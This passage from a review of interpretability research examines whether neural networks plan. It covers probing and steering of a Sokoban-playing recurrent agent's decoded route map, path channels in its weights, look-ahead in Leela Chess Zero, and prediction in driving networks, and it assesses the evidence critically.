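Bush and colleagues also tested the list hypothesis by training probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but beat the observation baseline only slightly. This is because the map can show that the agent will cross a square going left without showing when, and it doesn't show which path comes first where several meet.

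### How the decoded map changes

To see how the map develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose for both labels. They interpret this as an improving plan, but the score measures agreement with what the agent later did, not whether the plan would solve the level, so it would also rise if the network slowly settled on a bad route.

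The maps from individual levels are more informative. In one level, a box's decoded route first ran down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, the route changed to a longer one that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several often grew at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which explores from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

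The network also built routes in levels unlike any it had trained on. It connected boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the agent was missing from the board. When a new wall blocked a route partway through an episode, the map changed to a detour in all five published examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the map changed in only three of five. Bush and colleagues made these levels by hand and chose which examples to show, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

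Another experiment measured behaviour instead of reading maps. Each level had a box and a target at the end of a corridor, and another target in the corridor's entrance with a box right beside it. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them.

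| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4, apparently by mistake.) In the longest corridors, the decoded map at first showed the agent sealing the entrance. During the thinking steps, a path on the map extended backward from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the map changed to show the agent moving the near box aside.

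### Steering the agent onto a worse route

Next, Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the map. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of the squares on the short route. They also added the probe's weights for the appropriate direction to the activations of the squares where the long route begins, until the agent or box had gone that way. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

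| Edited layer | Walking, probe | Walking, random | Pushing, probe | Pushing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for walking. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe's vectors still did much better in most cases, and the agent went on to solve the level, which a badly damaged network would rarely do. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, success fell, especially for walking. Much of the walking result therefore came from marking squares as ones the agent would never enter.

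Researchers also used the probes to make the agent play better. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of 200 levels similar to the corridor levels. Editing the second layer to mark the corridor's entrance as a square the agent would enter, without changing the labels for boxes, was often enough for the agent to push the near box aside and solve the level. Editing the box's direction worked no better than random edits in the second layer, but it worked well in the third. Somewhere between these two layers, the network seems to use the agent's expected path to decide where the box should go.

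Bush and colleagues also found that the map became decodable during the same period of training in which the agent began to benefit from thinking steps. This fits their account, but many abilities improve together early in training. Probing and steering gave similar results in two DRC agents of other sizes and in a network without recurrence, where the decoded routes developed from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick.

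### Tests on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for about two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues trained theirs. They object that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on simple hand-made levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. This objection is fair for the steering tests, but not for the probe scores, which came from ordinary levels in a standard collection. However, those levels came from the collection's easiest class, while Taufeeque and colleagues used its hardest.

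Their probes were linear, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, and took as input 192 activations per square from all three layers combined. Besides the two direction labels, the researchers tried to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan was still forming.

They also changed the method of steering. Bush and colleagues added the same vector whatever the activations were. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that raised the probe's score for the desired label to a chosen level α:

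h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h)/|p|²

Here p holds the probe's weights for that label. For the direction labels, they also set the other labels' scores to zero, and they report needing this more precise edit to get any effect on hard levels. The average effect in the table is the share of edits after which the agent did what the new label specified. The best-case effect counts a success if any of three alternatives worked without getting a box obviously stuck. All figures are percentages.

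| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case figure because the network seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. The figures don't establish such resistance, which would be evidence that the network checks the consequences of its moves. If three independent attempts each succeed 49.3 per cent of the time, at least one succeeds 87 per cent of the time, so the best-case effect of 82.5 per cent can be explained without any resistance.

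The two studies agree about boxes. In both, a linear probe can read the direction of a box's next push from the activations at its square, editing those activations often redirects the box, and extra ticks bring the map closer to what the agent later does. On hard levels, the box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The studies used separately trained agents, but they aren't fully independent because they share a co-author and the later study adapted some of its labels from the earlier one.

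The two studies' results seem to conflict on the agent's own path, where edits succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in one study and 7.1 per cent in the other. Later work on the second agent suggests a reason. The activations that represent the agent's path affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. The agent wasn't pushing a box during the detour in the hand-made walking levels, but the tests on hard levels included many moments when it was.

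Taufeeque and colleagues also found that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of these early circles. When the researchers made the agent wait instead of circling, it then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The circles therefore seem to give the network more ticks before the agent pushes a box. The F1 of the decoded map also rose by 0.96 points a step during circles, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other episodes. But it was 17 points lower when the circles began, so it had more room to rise.

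### Finding the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's weights to find out how it builds the map. Each layer keeps 32 activations, called channels, for every square. They looked at all 96 channels and found many that each represent a direction on their own. For instance, one is active at the squares from which a box will move right. They classified 59 of the 96 as path channels, which hold the future movements of the boxes or the agent.

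They tested this classification by erasing what a channel had stored from earlier steps while letting the network recompute it from the current observation. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. Directly editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and using the probe worked in 20.7 per cent. The earlier probe had evidently found a real part of the network's plan, but it worked poorly for changing the agent's planned path.

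The weights between channels show how routes grow. Suppose a box can move right along a row until it reaches a wall. The network first activates the "right" channel at the box's square. One set of weights then copies the activation to the right, one square at a time. Another set does the same in reverse, starting from a target. Weaker connections lead from one direction's channel to another's, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. At the wall, the network puts a negative value in the channel. The same weights carry this value back along the row and erase the last part of the route, which lets a different route take over. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

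The researchers used this account to predict how to change the network's abilities. They multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which made longer routes stable, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other trained copies of the network. The account is partial because they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

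### A future move in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Like McGrath and colleagues, they studied the network alone, without the program's search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports a simple probe that predicts the best move two turns ahead, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. The probe was 92 per cent accurate in positions where Leela found a single best line of play.

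"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela uses the information it encodes about later moves. The method is patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a vector for each square of the board. The experiment replaced one square's vector with the vector from a slightly different position that had a different best move. This damaged Leela's choice of first move unusually badly when the square mattered for the later move. The paper also reports attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones.

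This is good evidence that the first move depends on something about the later one. It is weaker evidence that the network works through the moves in turn, because a learned tactical pattern would also depend on the squares where the tactic ends. Bush and colleagues describe it as evidence of look-ahead but say it doesn't address whether the network can plan more broadly.

Leela's network was also trained differently from the Sokoban agent. Leela plays against itself using its search, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search ranks highest, so it learns from a program that looks ahead. The Sokoban agent learned only from its rewards, which makes its map more surprising.

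### Predictions in driving networks

Jeon and colleagues compared three driving networks, two that learned by imitating recorded human driving and one that learned from rewards in a simulator. To find out how late the networks' predictions came before a collision, they examined simulated drives by one of the imitation networks and the reward-trained one. In both, the probe's signal for the nearby vehicle rose clearly only in the last ten steps, or one second, before the crash. The reward-trained network rarely crashed, so its result rests on few cases.

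A late prediction could cause a crash, but a situation that is hard to read could also cause both. Jeon and colleagues therefore edited the predictions, either moving another vehicle's predicted path into the car's way or correcting a mistaken prediction. The car's own decoded path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the first imitation network, 40 of 64 for the second and 37 of 58 for the reward-trained one, so the training method made little difference. Only 16, 13 and 5 of these cases, respectively, tested corrections. The outcome was also read from a second probe, so the test did not show whether the edits changed how the car drove.

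In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from the road. An imitation network and the reward-trained one both drove off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. This is evidence against careful planning, because a driver who plans around traffic should find an empty road easier. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks rely partly on the mere presence of other vehicles, probably because the training data nearly always contained some. Larger training sets reduced the problem.

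### From a decodable future to a plan

Suppose a network stores an instruction for every square, such as "if a box is here, push it right". A probe that reads these instructions can predict the agent's pushes many steps ahead, and reversing one will change the box's route. This satisfies Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan, which requires that a simple model can read future actions from the activations and that editing the activations changes those actions. But the instructions may come from a rule of thumb, such as "push each box towards the nearest target", in which case the network would be using a stored route without ever having predicted where it leads.

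Decoding and steering test whether the agent represents a route and whether it follows that route. They can't show that the agent evaluates the route, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires. Evidence of evaluation has to come from how the route changes.

In the corridor levels, the agent needed about one more thinking step for every four squares of corridor, which rules out the simplest rules of thumb. A rule that considers only nearby squares would fail in a long corridor however long the agent waited, and a memorised response to the whole pattern would work immediately. The result is consistent with the agent extending a path a little at a time. However, any signal that travels from square to square takes longer in a longer corridor, so the result is better evidence of step-by-step computation than of evaluation.

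The edit at the corridor's entrance is stronger evidence. It added only the information that the agent would enter a certain square, yet the network changed what it did with a box. If the parts of the plan were independent, changing one wouldn't affect another like this, so the network must have some way of detecting that two parts conflict and changing one of them. The weights found in 2025 suggest a similar process for obstacles, where a route that runs into a wall disappears from the end backwards. This is a narrow form of evaluation, since it checks whether a route is possible and not how good it is.

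Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their agent doesn't do this. A probe for the value of a plan failed, and they found no mechanism that compares the values of complete plans. The number of thinking steps that a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. This evidence isn't decisive, because they may have probed for the wrong form of value, and different levels would be hard for a different search method. The competition between routes that they later described could even be a crude way to select a plan if better routes have stronger activations, though nobody has shown that they do.

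The Sokoban agent probably plans by Bush and colleagues' definition. The rival explanation is also partly right, because each step follows a simple local rule: the network extends the route, turns it if it is blocked, or erases it if it fails. These rules amount to planning only because the network applies them repeatedly to moves it hasn't made and revises the result before it acts. Jenner and colleagues' results don't show such revision in Leela, and the driving experiments don't show that the decoded path guides the car.

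A direct test of search would need a level in which the network represents two workable routes for the same box. The researcher would change only the network's representation of one route's outcome, such as whether it leaves another box reachable, while keeping both routes the same. If the agent then switched routes, it would be choosing between them by their consequences.
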